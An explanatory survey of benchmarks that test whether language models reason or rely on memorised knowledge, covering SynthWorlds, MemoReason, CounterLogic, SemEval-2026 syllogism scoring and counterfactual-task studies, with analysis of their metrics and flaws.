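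A language model next invents a name for each named entity. The model receives the entity's type and the new names of any entities its name derives from, so when Vancouver becomes Metronis, George Vancouver becomes Altheon Metronis. The new names should not hint at the originals, as "Torioka" would hint at Tokyo. Every date moves 39 years later, which preserves the order of events and the intervals between them but puts some events in the future. For example, the invented counterpart of the science fiction writer Robert Silverberg wins an award in 2043. Gu and colleagues left out other figures, such as populations and heights, because readers could recognize a mountain 8,848 meters high as Everest whatever its name.

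A language model then writes the pages about the invented world, and afterwards puts the real names back in to produce the other corpus. This order keeps the model from adding facts it learned in training, since it learned none about Metronis. As a final check, the designers tell GPT-5-mini that each invented page has a real subject, ask it to identify that subject, and discard the pages where it succeeds. Each corpus has more than 6,000 pages. The process cost about $370, so evaluators can afford to make a new version if the old one gets into training data.

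The knowledge advantage gap, KA, is the difference between a model's scores in the two worlds:

KA = P<sub>R</sub> − P<sub>S</sub>

P<sub>R</sub> is the score with real names and P<sub>S</sub> is the score with synthetic (invented) ones. Gu and colleagues measured the gap between them on 1,200 pairs of questions. Each question combines two to four facts from different pages. One question, for example, asks for the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born. The table gives F1 scores for GPT-5-mini and the range of gaps for three other models.

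| What the model receives | Real names | Invented names | Gap | Gap for three other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 15.5 to 19.8 |
| Results of one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 20.1 to 21.5 |
| Results of repeated searches, with reasoning in between | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 to 14.7 |
| All the necessary pages, plus some irrelevant ones | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | −10.3 to −4.9 |

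The near-zero score on closed-book questions with invented names shows that renaming prevents a model from answering from memory. The closed-book gap of about 20 points therefore comes almost entirely from world knowledge.

A single search helps in both worlds, but it helps more in the real one. The question about Reynolds does not mention Vancouver, so one search may find the page about Reynolds and miss the page about the city. A model that already knows about Vancouver can fill in the missing step, but it can't do this when reading about invented people. Letting the model search again after each step of reasoning narrows the gap but does not close it, because the model can read the name of the birthplace and then look it up.

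Much of the remaining gap comes from the search results. With one search, GPT-5-mini's top five results contained 56% of the necessary pages in the real world and 45% in the invented one. With repeated searches, the figures were 59% and 52%. The search system uses a language model to index the pages, and Gu and colleagues suggest that such systems may work less well on unfamiliar material. The gap therefore reflects both the search and the model's ability to reason from what it finds.

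The gap can narrow without any improvement if the score with real names falls more than the score with invented ones. For the small open model gpt-oss-20b, the gap was 20.8 points with one search and 12.3 with repeated searches. Both scores fell, from 41.0 to 30.7 with real names and from 20.2 to 18.4 with invented ones, because the model had trouble following the format that the repeated searches required.

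### Finding a way through linked pages

In the other SynthWorlds task, a model starts on one page and has to reach another by clicking links, within 30 steps. The shortest route is typically about five steps. Sometimes the model sees only the links on each page, and sometimes it sees the text as well.

With links only, GPT-5-mini reached the target in 50.8% of attempts in the real world and 19.8% in the invented one. When it could also see the text, its success rate rose only slightly in the real world, to 52.3%, but rose to 30.6% in the invented one. The gap fell from 31.0 points to 21.7. Across six models, the gap ranged from 15 to 31 points with links only and from 9 to 22 with the text.

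The models' written reasoning helps explain the difference. While navigating to the page about the Brussels metropolitan area, one model wrote that Ghent is in Belgium and so probably links to pages about Brussels, although nothing it had seen so far mentioned Belgium. When the models could see only links, GPT-5-mini mentioned at least one such unseen entity in 48% of its steps, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 60%. When they could read the text, the rates fell to 35% and 15%.

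A large gap on this task shows how much harder the task becomes when the model doesn't know what the links refer to. It does not mean that the model reasons badly or is reciting answers, because using geography to choose a link is sensible and involves reasoning.

### Worlds with no real counterpart

PhantomWiki, by Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025), generates its articles from scratch instead of altering real text. Its program creates a community of fictional people, connects them through family and friendship, and uses a template to produce an article about each person. The questions follow chains of relations, such as "Who is the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice?", and a logic program computes the answers. Other tests, such as PrOntoQA, use invented categories as well as invented individuals.

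Generated worlds are easy to produce and have exact answer keys. But without scores on a matching real-world version for comparison, an evaluator can't tell whether a model failed because the problem was too hard or because the model was missing knowledge it usually relies on.

These worlds can also be used for training. *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Saravana Selvam et al., 2026) trained four small models to search PhantomWiki articles and then tested them on SynthWorlds. The gap for Qwen2.5-3B was 8 points before training. It fell to zero after training in the invented worlds, but rose to 11 when the model was trained instead on real questions about Wikipedia. Training in invented worlds also eliminated the gap for a larger Qwen model. The gaps for the other two models barely changed, going from about 5 to 4 and from 7 to 8, although their scores rose in both worlds. The size of the gap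 therefore depends partly on what a model was trained on, and a model can become much better at searching without relying any less on world knowledge.

### MemoReason

The SynthWorlds pages are newly written even when they describe the real world. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from documents that models have probably seen in training. It turns 100 texts, mostly introductions to Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects such as the Apollo program and Toyota, into templates whose names, numbers and dates can be replaced.

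Each template has 12 questions, for a total of 1,200. The four types of question test finding a fact stated in the text, arithmetic, reasoning about time, and other kinds of inference. The replacements change the answer to a third of the questions and leave it the same for another third. For the rest, the document doesn't contain the answer, so the model should reply that it cannot be determined.

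Replacing numbers requires many more rules than replacing names. If a text mentions 14 casualties, of whom 9 were injured and 5 died, the new figures must also add up. A number that goes with a plural noun must be at least two, and an event described as happening "a year later" must still happen one year later. A program finds numbers that satisfy all of these rules and are reasonably close to the originals, so that lifespans, for example, stay realistic. Tighidet and colleagues also toned down phrases such as "the greatest sprinter", which could identify a person even after the name is replaced.

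An AI system based on Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the templates, and 15 people checked them. Almost half of the questions and answers needed correction. The work took about 200 hours, or two hours per document. A program then produced ten fictitious versions of every document, which gave 12,000 fictitious questions to compare with the originals.

Nine models were given the document and told to answer the questions without using outside knowledge. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, all nine did significantly worse on the fictitious versions, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. For eight of the nine, the drop was largest on inference questions, which follow less regular patterns than arithmetic or date questions.

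All nine models also did worse at finding changed facts that the document stated outright, six of them significantly. Only three did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same. If invented text were simply harder to reason about, scores on these questions should have fallen about as much as on the others.

Across all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate model on both versions. Its score fell from 95.67% on the original documents to 92.30% on the fictitious ones, so its error rate rose by a factor of about 1.8. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.4 points but started from 78.25%, so, as with SynthWorlds, a model can have a small gap and still perform poorly.

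### Mixing real and invented content

Tighidet and colleagues also tried replacing only a random subset of the names and numbers in each document. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy was lowest, at 91.88%, when they replaced 80% of them, and rose slightly to 92.30% when they replaced them all. Of the six other models tested this way, five also did worst somewhere between 50% and 80% replacement and then recovered a little, while the sixth leveled off.

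These recoveries were all smaller than one point, so they may be due to chance. But they are what one would expect if contradictions themselves cause some errors. A half-changed passage might have Jesse Owens winning six gold medals at the Corran Games, which conflicts with the facts about Owens in a model's training data, and changing every name removes that conflict.

More reasoning did not remove the gap. GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how much it reasons before answering:

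| Reasoning effort | Original documents | Fictitious documents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75% | 87.65% | 3.10 |
| Medium | 94.25% | 89.90% | 4.35 |
| High | 92.67% | 88.31% | 4.36 |

For both kinds of document, going from low to medium effort helped and going from medium to high hurt. The three gaps do not differ significantly. A comparison of two versions of OLMo-3-7B gave a similar result. The version trained to reason at length did 15.0 points better on the original reasoning questions and 12.6 points better on the fictitious ones.

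### Did the models recite the original answers?

Tighidet and colleagues report that when models failed reasoning questions about fictitious documents, they rarely gave the original document's answer, which would be like saying that Tavin Morrel won four gold medals. Such answers made up only 1.0% to 3.2% of the failures, depending on the model. They would be common if the drop came from models recalling stored answers instead of reasoning.

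These figures probably understate how often it happened. For a related test, the paper explains that the rate is an average over questions and that a question with no failures counts as zero. The main figures seem to be calculated the same way. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a rate of 1.0% on questions about stated facts. It failed those questions 41 times, so even one match would be 2.4% of its failures.

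We can still calculate an upper limit on the share of Claude's failures that were recited answers. There were 300 reasoning questions with changed answers, each in ten versions. If Claude's rate of 2.0% is an average over those questions, it is equivalent to six questions on which every wrong answer matched the original. Even if Claude failed all ten versions of each, that is at most 60 of its 325 failures, or less than a fifth. By the same calculation, the limit is lower for the other eight models.

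So when models fail, it is usually not because they recognize the original text and give its answer. The lack of familiar names does not fully explain this. In the related test, Tighidet and colleagues kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates, and four models still gave the original answer at rates of only 2.0% to 3.2%.

But memory may still have helped with the original documents. What a model remembers agrees with what it reads in them, so a remembered date could make up for a misread sentence. Changing the names removes that help, and the resulting errors need not resemble the original answer. This could also explain why models lost less on questions whose answers stayed the same, if those answers are less often facts that a model would remember. However, the OLMo model trained to reason at length did not show a larger gap on documents whose names appeared more often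 in its training data, which counts against a simple version of this idea.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

When models had all the necessary documents, SynthWorlds found that they did as well or better with invented names, while MemoReason found that they did worse. The two papers have two models in common. The SynthWorlds figures below are F1 scores, and the MemoReason figures are percentages of correct answers.

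| Model | SynthWorlds, real | SynthWorlds, invented | MemoReason, real | MemoReason, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 66.4 | 76.7 | 90.8 | 87.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.6 | 82.8 | 93.7 | 90.3 |

The choice of models therefore can't explain the disagreement. Gu and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge distracts models from the text, and some of their examples show how this might happen. One question refers to Philipp Lenard as "the winner of Matteucci Medal", an Italian physics prize that many others have won, including Albert Einstein and Marie Curie. In the invented version, a model knows of no winners except those in the documents. The real-world page about Robert Silverberg states that he still lives in Brooklyn, although he moved to California in the 1970s. Such conflicts with what a model knows should make the real-world material harder.

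The scoring may also have contributed. F1 rewards only matching words, and real people often go by several names. If the key has "William I, German Emperor" and a model answers "Wilhelm I", only "I" matches, and the answer scores about 33 out of 100. A model reading about an invented emperor has only the document's version of the name to use. MemoReason avoids this problem by having a language model check any answer that doesn't exactly match the key and judge whether it means the same thing.

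The instructions also differed. MemoReason told models to use only the document and to reply with a single line. SynthWorlds asked them to explain their reasoning step by step and did not rule out outside knowledge, so that knowledge could more easily interfere.

Other differences could explain why models lost points on MemoReason. Its original documents are largely texts that models have probably read many times, so replacing the names also makes familiar sentences less familiar. Neither version of the SynthWorlds documents is familiar in that way. MemoReason also changes quantities, which SynthWorlds leaves out, and the new numbers may make the arithmetic harder.

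Some of the fictitious documents may also make less sense than the originals. In one, the present government of a country called Velanthor is the "Sovereign Pact Stability Council, a semi-presidential system". The original is evidently Wikipedia's introduction to France, in which the semi-presidential system is the Fifth Republic. The replacement changed the type of entity from a republic to a council, which can't be a system of government.

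Tighidet and colleagues provide some evidence on the separate effects of names and numbers. They tested three models after changing one or the other, using only questions whose answers stayed the same. Changing the names lowered one OLMo model's score by 3.8 points, while changing the numbers and dates had no clear effect on it. For Qwen3.5-35B, changing the numbers and dates lowered the score by 4.5 points, while changing the names had no clear effect. Neither change clearly affected the other OLMo model. Losing familiar names can therefore lower a model's score even when the numbers stay the same, but new numbers can also cause a drop that looks like a loss of familiarity.

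Neither benchmark separates the remaining explanations. Having a language model judge the SynthWorlds answers would show how much of the advantage for invented names comes from the scoring. Rewording the MemoReason originals while keeping the real names and numbers would show how much of the loss comes from familiar sentences.

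## Arguments with false premises or conclusions

Invented names prevent a model from using its knowledge of a subject. Another kind of test uses familiar words but arranges them so that relying on this knowledge leads to the wrong answer. For example, every line of the argument "All roses are flowers. All flowers are plants. So all roses are plants." is true. Swapping "roses" and "plants" makes every line false, but the argument is still valid because its form hasn't changed.

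A full test includes all four combinations of validity and plausibility, as the syllogisms about whales and lizards do. Researchers call this a crossed design and each combination a cell. Comparing plausible and implausible arguments of the same validity shows how much content affects a model's judgments. Researchers can also measure how well the model distinguishes valid from invalid arguments by comparing those of the same plausibility.

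### Early tests of language models

Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues applied this design to language models in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (preprint 2022; *PNAS Nexus*, 2024). They gave models and people syllogisms whose content agreed with common beliefs, contradicted them or consisted of made-up words. Like the students at Plymouth, the models judged the syllogisms more accurately when logic and belief led to the same answer.

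The same study used the Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. In the standard version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and participants must choose which cards to turn over to check it. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people leave out the 7. They do far better when the rule is that beer drinkers must be over a certain age and the cards show drinks and ages, although the logic is the same.

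The models also did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. The large models did much better on this task than the people in the study, who made different kinds of mistakes. Comparing realistic and arbitrary rules is less clean than the comparison with syllogisms, though, because a rule about drinking age concerns what people are allowed to do, while a rule about vowels describes some cards. Psychologists have long argued over whether that difference explains the improvement with realistic rules.

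Saparov and He's *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) introduced PrOntoQA, which tests longer chains of inference with true, false and invented content. A program creates a small system of categories, describes it in simple sentences and asks whether something is true of a particular individual. The categories can be real and correctly related, real but wrongly related, or invented. Saparov and He also checked each step of the models' written reasoning against the rules. The GPT-3 models they tested did best with real, correctly related categories, but most of their individual steps were correct even with invented ones. The models had more trouble planning, and when several valid steps were available, they often took one that did not lead to the answer.

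### CounterLogic

*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) introduced CounterLogic, a benchmark of 1,800 arguments. A program builds the sentences from ten sets of nested categories, such as siameses, cats and felines, or sedans, cars and vehicles. It puts two names from a set into one of four patterns: "All A are B", "Some A are not B", "No A are B" and "Some A are B". In the first pattern, putting the narrower category first gives a true sentence, such as "All siameses are cats", and inverting the names gives a false one, "All cats are siameses". Half of the examples use the inverted order.

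These sentences then take the place of the letters in nine argument forms, with 200 examples of each.

| Form | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | If p then q; p | q |
| Modus tollens | If p then q; not q | not p |
| Hypothetical syllogism | If p then q; if q then r | If p then r |
| Disjunctive syllogism | p or q; not p | q |
| Constructive dilemma | If p then q; if r then s; p or r | q or s |
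| Destructive dilemma | If p then q; if r then s; not q or not s | not p or not r |
| Bidirectional dilemma | If p then q; if r then s; p or not s | q or not r |
| Commutation | p | q or p |
| Material implication | If p then q | not p or q |

Here is an example of a disjunctive syllogism with a false premise: "Either all siameses are cats or all cats are siameses; some siameses are not cats; therefore, all cats are siameses." The conclusion follows from the premises, but a model must accept the false premise that some siameses are not cats to reach it. The designers call such an argument "knowledge-conflicting" and use "knowledge-aligned" for arguments whose content is true in the real world.

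GPT-4o then rewrote each argument as a short passage and a question, so that models could not just recognize a memorized form. According to one passage, if all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes, but some aircraft are not planes. The question is whether any cars are not vehicles. By modus tollens, the answer is yes, but a small DeepSeek model repeatedly answered no. With "cars" and "vehicles" swapped, the model answered yes, which is correct and also true in the real world.

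The designers told GPT-4o to leave out phrases such as "in this context", so the question alone seems to be about real cars. But the accompanying instructions tell models to rely only on the premises. Some of the categories are also questionable. CounterLogic treats all evergreens as trees, although many are shrubs, and it treats only some felines as cats, although people often call lions big cats.

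Joishy and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025 on CounterLogic and five other sets of questions. On valid arguments, the models averaged 72% when the content agreed with world knowledge and 58% when it conflicted with it, a drop of 14 percentage points. An early version of the paper gave the average drop as 27 points, which the current version reports for Hierarchical Syllogisms alone. The table shows averages over the 11 models.

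| Questions | Knowledge-aligned (%) | Knowledge-conflicting (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterLogic | 75.6 | 71.3 | 4 |
| Hierarchical Syllogisms | 95.7 | 68.5 | 27 |
| FOLIO | 88.5 | 73.1 | 15 |
| LogicBench | 81.5 | 63.7 | 18 |
| KNOT, explicit conflicts | 58.9 | 54.7 | 4 |
| KNOT, implicit conflicts | 32.3 | 19.1 | 13 |

CounterLogic, which the researchers built to expose this problem, shows one of the smallest gaps. The larger gaps on FOLIO and LogicBench are harder to interpret because only CounterLogic and Hierarchical Syllogisms came with plausibility labels. For the other datasets, the researchers asked the models whether each conclusion was true and used the answers as labels. On KNOT, this produced about 15 conflicting items for every aligned one, so its aligned averages come from few items.

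The gap between aligned and conflicting items also varied a great deal by model. On Hierarchical Syllogisms, the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 88% on aligned items but 28% on conflicting ones. The two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, had gaps of one point or less.

In a further test on syllogisms, the researchers replaced the nouns with random strings of letters. Models were less accurate on these than on syllogisms that agreed with world knowledge, but more accurate than on those that conflicted with it. This suggests that knowledge helps models when it agrees with the argument and hurts them when it conflicts, so the accuracy gap between those two versions is larger than the harm alone.

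Among CounterLogic's nine forms, the gap was minimal for modus ponens and the hypothetical syllogism, but it exceeded 30 points for the disjunctive syllogism and the destructive dilemma, both of which involve negation. These figures are hard to reconcile with the average gap of 4 points in the table. If all nine forms are equally common, two gaps of 30 points would produce an average of almost 7 even if the other seven forms had no gap. An average of 4 would then require models to do better on conflicting content in some of the other forms, but Joishy and colleagues report that all nine forms show the drop.

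Joishy and colleagues also lengthened the arguments by replacing "if p then q" with "if p then x" and "if x then q", or with a longer chain. The gap stayed about the same as the chains grew, so they concluded that it does not come from models losing track of long deductions. But the intermediate sentences, such as x, are always true. If p is true and q is false, only the last link in the chain conflicts with the facts, so a longer argument need not conflict with them more than a short one does. The experiment also leaves out the disjunctive syllogism, the form with the largest gap, because it has no "if" statement to extend.

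### Reasoning worse or answering differently

All of these gaps come from valid arguments, where a gap can arise in two ways. The table gives invented figures for how often two models call an argument valid.

| | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| Model B | 90% | 70% | 30% | 50% |

Model A accepts valid arguments 60 percentage points more often than invalid ones, whether or not the content is plausible. It has a response bias, because it accepts both valid and invalid arguments 20 points more often when the content is plausible. Model B gets worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the content is implausible, and the gap between its acceptance rates for the two falls from 60 points to 20. Model A is right 80% of the time with either kind of content, while Model B drops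 from 80% to 60%.

The two models perform identically on valid arguments, each with a 20-point gap. CounterLogic's main figure plots only valid arguments, so readers cannot tell from it which kind of model it describes.

Joishy and colleagues do use the invalid arguments in another measure, the rate of "yes" answers for believable content minus the rate for unbelievable content. This difference is 20 points for Model A and zero for Model B, so it detects response bias but would miss Model B's problem. The real models mostly had large positive differences, which is evidence of response bias on a balanced benchmark such as CounterLogic. But if the believable conclusions in a set of questions are more often valid than the unbelievable ones, even a perfect reasoner will have a positive difference.

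The overall scores suggest that some models also tend to answer "no" regardless of content. GPT-4o was right on about 62% of CounterLogic's valid arguments and 79% of all arguments in the dataset. Since half of the arguments are invalid, it must have been right on about 96% of those. The invalid arguments may also be easier to judge, because part of each conclusion was replaced with an unrelated statement. A model can therefore reject many of them without spotting a tempting fallacy, such as concluding that whales are mammals because they breathe air.

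Psychologists have had the same debate about people. In the second experiment by Evans and colleagues, students accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, by 20 percentage points when the conclusion was believable and by 49 when it was unbelievable. Many psychologists took this to mean that people reason more carefully about conclusions they doubt.

Dube, Rotello and Heit challenged that reading in *Assessing the belief bias effect with ROCs* (2010). They used signal detection theory, which assumes that a person calls an argument valid if it seems strong enough. Discrimination is how much stronger valid arguments seem than invalid ones, and response bias is how strong an argument has to seem before the person accepts it. Under this theory, a change in response bias can alter the difference between the acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments even when discrimination stays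 the same. For example, a person who already accepts nearly every valid argument can accept only a few more of them, but can still accept many more invalid ones.

Dube and colleagues therefore asked people how confident they were in each judgment, to estimate discrimination across a range of thresholds. In three experiments, they found that believability changed the threshold but not discrimination. Klauer and Kellen (2011) responded that a rival model could also explain the confidence ratings, and Dube and colleagues defended their conclusion in a reply.

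In a 2018 meta-analysis of 22 studies with 993 participants, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues found that believability had no general effect on discrimination but did affect it in some groups of people. The same may be true of language models, so an average over 11 of them could combine several that resemble Model A with a few that resemble Model B.

### SemEval-2026 Task 11

SemEval is an annual competition in which teams build systems for the same language tasks. For Task 11 of the 2026 edition, teams had to build systems that judge whether a syllogism is valid, regardless of its plausibility. The training set contains 960 English syllogisms, divided almost equally among the four combinations of validity and plausibility. In one of SemEval's examples, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion that every canine is a mammal is true but does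 not follow from them.

There were four subtasks:

- **Subtask 1:** judge English syllogisms.
- **Subtask 2:** judge English syllogisms that come with irrelevant premises, and pick out the relevant ones.
- **Subtask 3:** judge syllogisms in 12 languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu.
- **Subtask 4:** do the same as in Subtask 2, in all 12 languages.

The competition measured content effect (CE) from the accuracy in each cell. With V for valid, I for invalid, and *p* and *i* for plausible and implausible,

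CE = (|V<sub>p</sub> − V<sub>i</sub>| + |I<sub>p</sub> − I<sub>i</sub>| + |V<sub>p</sub> − I<sub>p</sub>| + |V<sub>i</sub> − I<sub>i</sub>|) / 4.

The first two differences compare plausible with implausible arguments. The other two compare valid with invalid ones, so they reflect any general preference for answering "valid" or "invalid". CE is zero only if accuracy is the same in all four cells.

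This formula partly measures effects unrelated to content. In one experiment in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026), a language model translated each syllogism into logical notation, and a program called Z3 decided whether it was valid. Accuracy was 51% on valid plausible arguments and 54% on valid implausible ones, compared with 98% on invalid plausible arguments and 97% on invalid implausible ones. Plausibility changed accuracy by less than four points, but the CE was about 26. Accuracy was lower on valid arguments because a translation mistake usually breaks a valid argument but seldom makes an invalid one valid.

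CE also does not distinguish response bias from a loss of discrimination. Model A's accuracies in the four cells are 90%, 70%, 70% and 90%, and Model B's are 90%, 70%, 70% and 50%. All four differences are 20 points for both models, so both have a CE of 20.

### A score that punishes single mistakes

SemEval's task page describes the ranking as the ratio of accuracy to content effect, which would be undefined for a system with no content effect. The score that the teams report is

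Score = Acc / (1 + ln(1 + CE)),

where Acc is the percentage of correct answers. For Subtasks 2 and 4, the average of accuracy and an F1 score for choosing the right premises takes its place. A system with 95% accuracy and a CE of 5 scores 95/(1 + ln 6), or about 34. A system with 90% accuracy and a CE of 0 scores 90, because ln 1 is zero. The second system makes twice as many mistakes, but it scores more than twice as high because its mistakes are evenly spread.

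The logarithm rises fastest near zero, so the score is most sensitive when the content effect (CE) is smallest. On the Subtask 1 leaderboard, one team made a single mistake in the 191 test arguments (99.48% accuracy) but scored only 57.68 because its CE was 1.06. Another team made four mistakes (97.91% accuracy) and scored 95.81, with a CE of 0.02, as it would be with one mistake in each cell.

Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out how large a content effect would arise by chance. Suppose that a system has the same underlying accuracy *a*, written as a fraction, in every cell, and that each cell has *N* arguments. The percentage it gets right in one cell varies with a standard deviation of 100√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*N*). The difference between two cells has a standard deviation √2 times as large, and the average size of such a difference, ignoring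 its sign, is √(2/π) times that. So the expected content effect of an unbiased system is

CE ≈ 200√(*a*(1 − *a*)/(π*N*)).

The test set has about 48 arguments per cell. At 98% accuracy, the formula gives a content effect of about 2.3, which lowers the score to about 45. When Kartáč and colleagues compared the real submissions to Subtask 1 with simulated unbiased systems, only four had a content effect significantly larger than chance would produce. A larger test set would help, but even with 1,000 arguments, one mistake takes more than 15 points off a perfect score.

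This makes many reported improvements hard to interpret. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a model on arguments with abstract placeholders instead of real nouns. It reached 96.34% accuracy with a content effect (CE) of 2.15, for a score of 44.86. By the formula, an unbiased system with that accuracy would have an expected CE of about 3.1, so the training may have removed the content effect entirely. The score is still less than half of the maximum because the model made seven mistakes.

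### A perfect score from a lookup table

At least nine of the 35 teams on the Subtask 1 leaderboard scored a perfect 100. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (*ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, 2026) did so by using Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite each argument in a standard form and a short program to look up that form in a table, so no language model judged any arguments. Fu, He and colleagues (*YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, 2026) also scored 100 with a parser and a lookup table.

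A table is enough because syllogisms have only 256 forms. Each of the three statements is one of four types (all, no, some, or some-not), which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The term that the two premises share can be in four arrangements, which brings the total to 256. Of these, 24 are valid in traditional logic. The argument about canines becomes "Some A are not B. No B are C. So all A are C." That form is not among the 24, so the program returns "invalid" without any information about canines, fish or mammals.

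The program cannot be biased by content because it never receives any. Its perfect score reflects the whole system, though, and reveals little about the language model's ability to reason. When Gemini judged the arguments directly, it had 98.43% accuracy and a CE of 2.13, for a score of 45.74. An unbiased system with the same accuracy would have an expected CE of about 2.0. So the 54-point difference in score comes from a few mistakes, and there is little sign that plausibility caused them.

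Muhamad and colleagues attribute some of these errors to plausibility. In their example, no bikes are cars and all bikes are vehicles, so some vehicles are bikes. Gemini called this argument valid, but the answer key lists it as invalid. The competition used traditional logic, which assumes that the categories in a statement like "All bikes are vehicles" have members. Under that assumption, the second premise alone guarantees that some vehicles are bikes. Kartáč and colleagues found an argument of the same form about birds, fish and animals, and explain that the key counts it as invalid because it does not have the structure of a proper syllogism. The term shared by the premises should not appear in the conclusion of a syllogism, but "bikes" appears in both premises and the conclusion.

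Gemini was right by the ordinary definition of validity. The lookup table agreed with the answer key because both use the same classification of syllogisms. To get a perfect score on this test, a system must reject some conclusions that follow from their premises.

Other disagreements are about what an English sentence means. The answer key treats "It is not true that any flower is a plant" as meaning that no flowers are plants, while the system that Kartáč and colleagues built took it to mean that not all flowers are. The researchers also found ten arguments that were simply mislabeled among the first 500 in the training data. In one, all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, so no birds are not flightless. The conclusion follows, but the label was "invalid". They found no such mistakes in the test set.

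The lookup table also depends on a good translation into standard form, and an argument's content can still affect that translation. In the system that used Z3 to settle close votes among language models, Z3 wrongly overruled the majority 11 times. Each time, it rejected a valid argument that the language model had mistranslated, and eight of the 11 arguments had implausible content. One began "There are no humans that are not made of glass", which means that all humans are made of glass, but the language model took it to mean that no humans are. Akinfaderin and Diallo suggest that absurd premises may make translation harder, though 11 cases are too few to be sure.

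Translation between human languages caused a different problem. One English argument in the set was that not every dog is a poodle and every dog is a canine, so some canines are not poodles. The French version uses "chien" for both "dog" and "canine", so its second premise is that every dog is a dog. The argument is still valid because its conclusion now repeats the first premise, but the program rejected it for having two terms instead of the three a syllogism requires. Muhamad and colleagues avoided such failures by translating the arguments into English first, and scored 100 on Subtask 3 as well.

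Subtask 4, which included irrelevant premises in many languages, was harder. The best score was 97.18 and the second best was 49.51. A lookup table does not help a system decide which sentences belong to the argument. This table also would not cover most of CounterLogic's forms, which combine whole statements with "if" and "or", although a general theorem prover could handle them.

Subtask 1 can also be solved without a table of forms. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a small text classifier on about 23,500 syllogisms, most of which a program had generated from the 256 forms. Some used real nouns and others used meaningless symbols. Every version of the classifier scored 100, including one trained without any of the team's methods for reducing bias. The classifier may have learned to ignore content, but it was trained on the same limited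 set of forms that the test used. Testing whether it could reason more generally would require forms that were missing from its training data.

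## Familiar tasks with changed rules

A text classifier can score 100 on syllogisms after training on the same 256 forms that the test uses. Language models' training data likewise contains many examples of common tasks, such as ordinary sums, Python programs and chess games. To test whether the resulting skills depend on the usual conditions, Wu and colleagues change a task's conditions but keep its general procedure.

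"Reasoning or Reciting?" describes a task as a function *f*<sub>*w*</sub> that turns an input *x* into an output *y* under a set of conditions *w*, which it calls a world model. The default world is the set of conditions that people usually assume without mentioning them. In an addition task, for example, *x* might be 27 + 62, and *w* includes the number base. The default is base 10, which gives 89.

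In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. To add 27 and 62, we start with the right-hand digits, 7 and 2, which add up to nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. The left-hand digits, 2 and 6, add up to nine with the carried 1, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. The answer is 100. In base 10, the same sum is 25 + 56 = 81, and 81 is 9 × 9, which is written as 100 in base 9.

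A model that knows how addition works in general should add in base 9 about as well as it does in base 10. A model that relies on familiar sums would answer 27 + 62 with 89, although the base-9 answer is 100. Wu and colleagues used only base-9 problems on which the two bases give different answers, so a model could not get any of them right by ignoring the base.

"Reasoning or Reciting?" calls the changed versions of its tasks "counterfactual", although base 9 is just less common than base 10, not false. The paper does not claim that models have never seen base 9. Each changed task has a default version for comparison, which the redefined operators in KOR-Bench lack.

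The study covers 11 tasks. In one, models predict what a program will print in "ThonPy", an imaginary version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero. In others, they find the subject and verb in English sentences with rearranged word order, place furniture in a room whose compass directions have moved, write code to draw a house upside down, or work out chords for a guitar with retuned strings. The table gives percentage scores for the original 2023 version of GPT-4 on four of the tasks, when prompted to think step by step.

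| Task | Default condition | Changed condition | Default score | Changed score | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predict a program's output | Lists start at 0 | Lists start at 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Usual starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
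| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises mostly true | Premises rewritten to be false | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that a drop can have different causes. Half of the chess openings were legal only in ordinary chess and the other half only in the altered game, so applying the ordinary rules to the altered game would always give the wrong answer. If GPT-4 had ignored the swap and judged the openings as accurately as it did in ordinary chess, it would have scored about 12%. It scored 53.6%, about what guessing would produce, so it had become unreliable at judging the openings rather than simply applying the ordinary rules.

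### Did the model understand the change?

A model may also fail because it misread or ignored the instruction about the new condition. To detect this, Wu and colleagues use a counterfactual comprehension check, a simpler question whose answer depends on the change. For chess, they ask where the knights and bishops start. For ThonPy, one of the questions is what `"qrstu"[4]` refers to, which is "t" when counting starts at one but "u" in ordinary Python.

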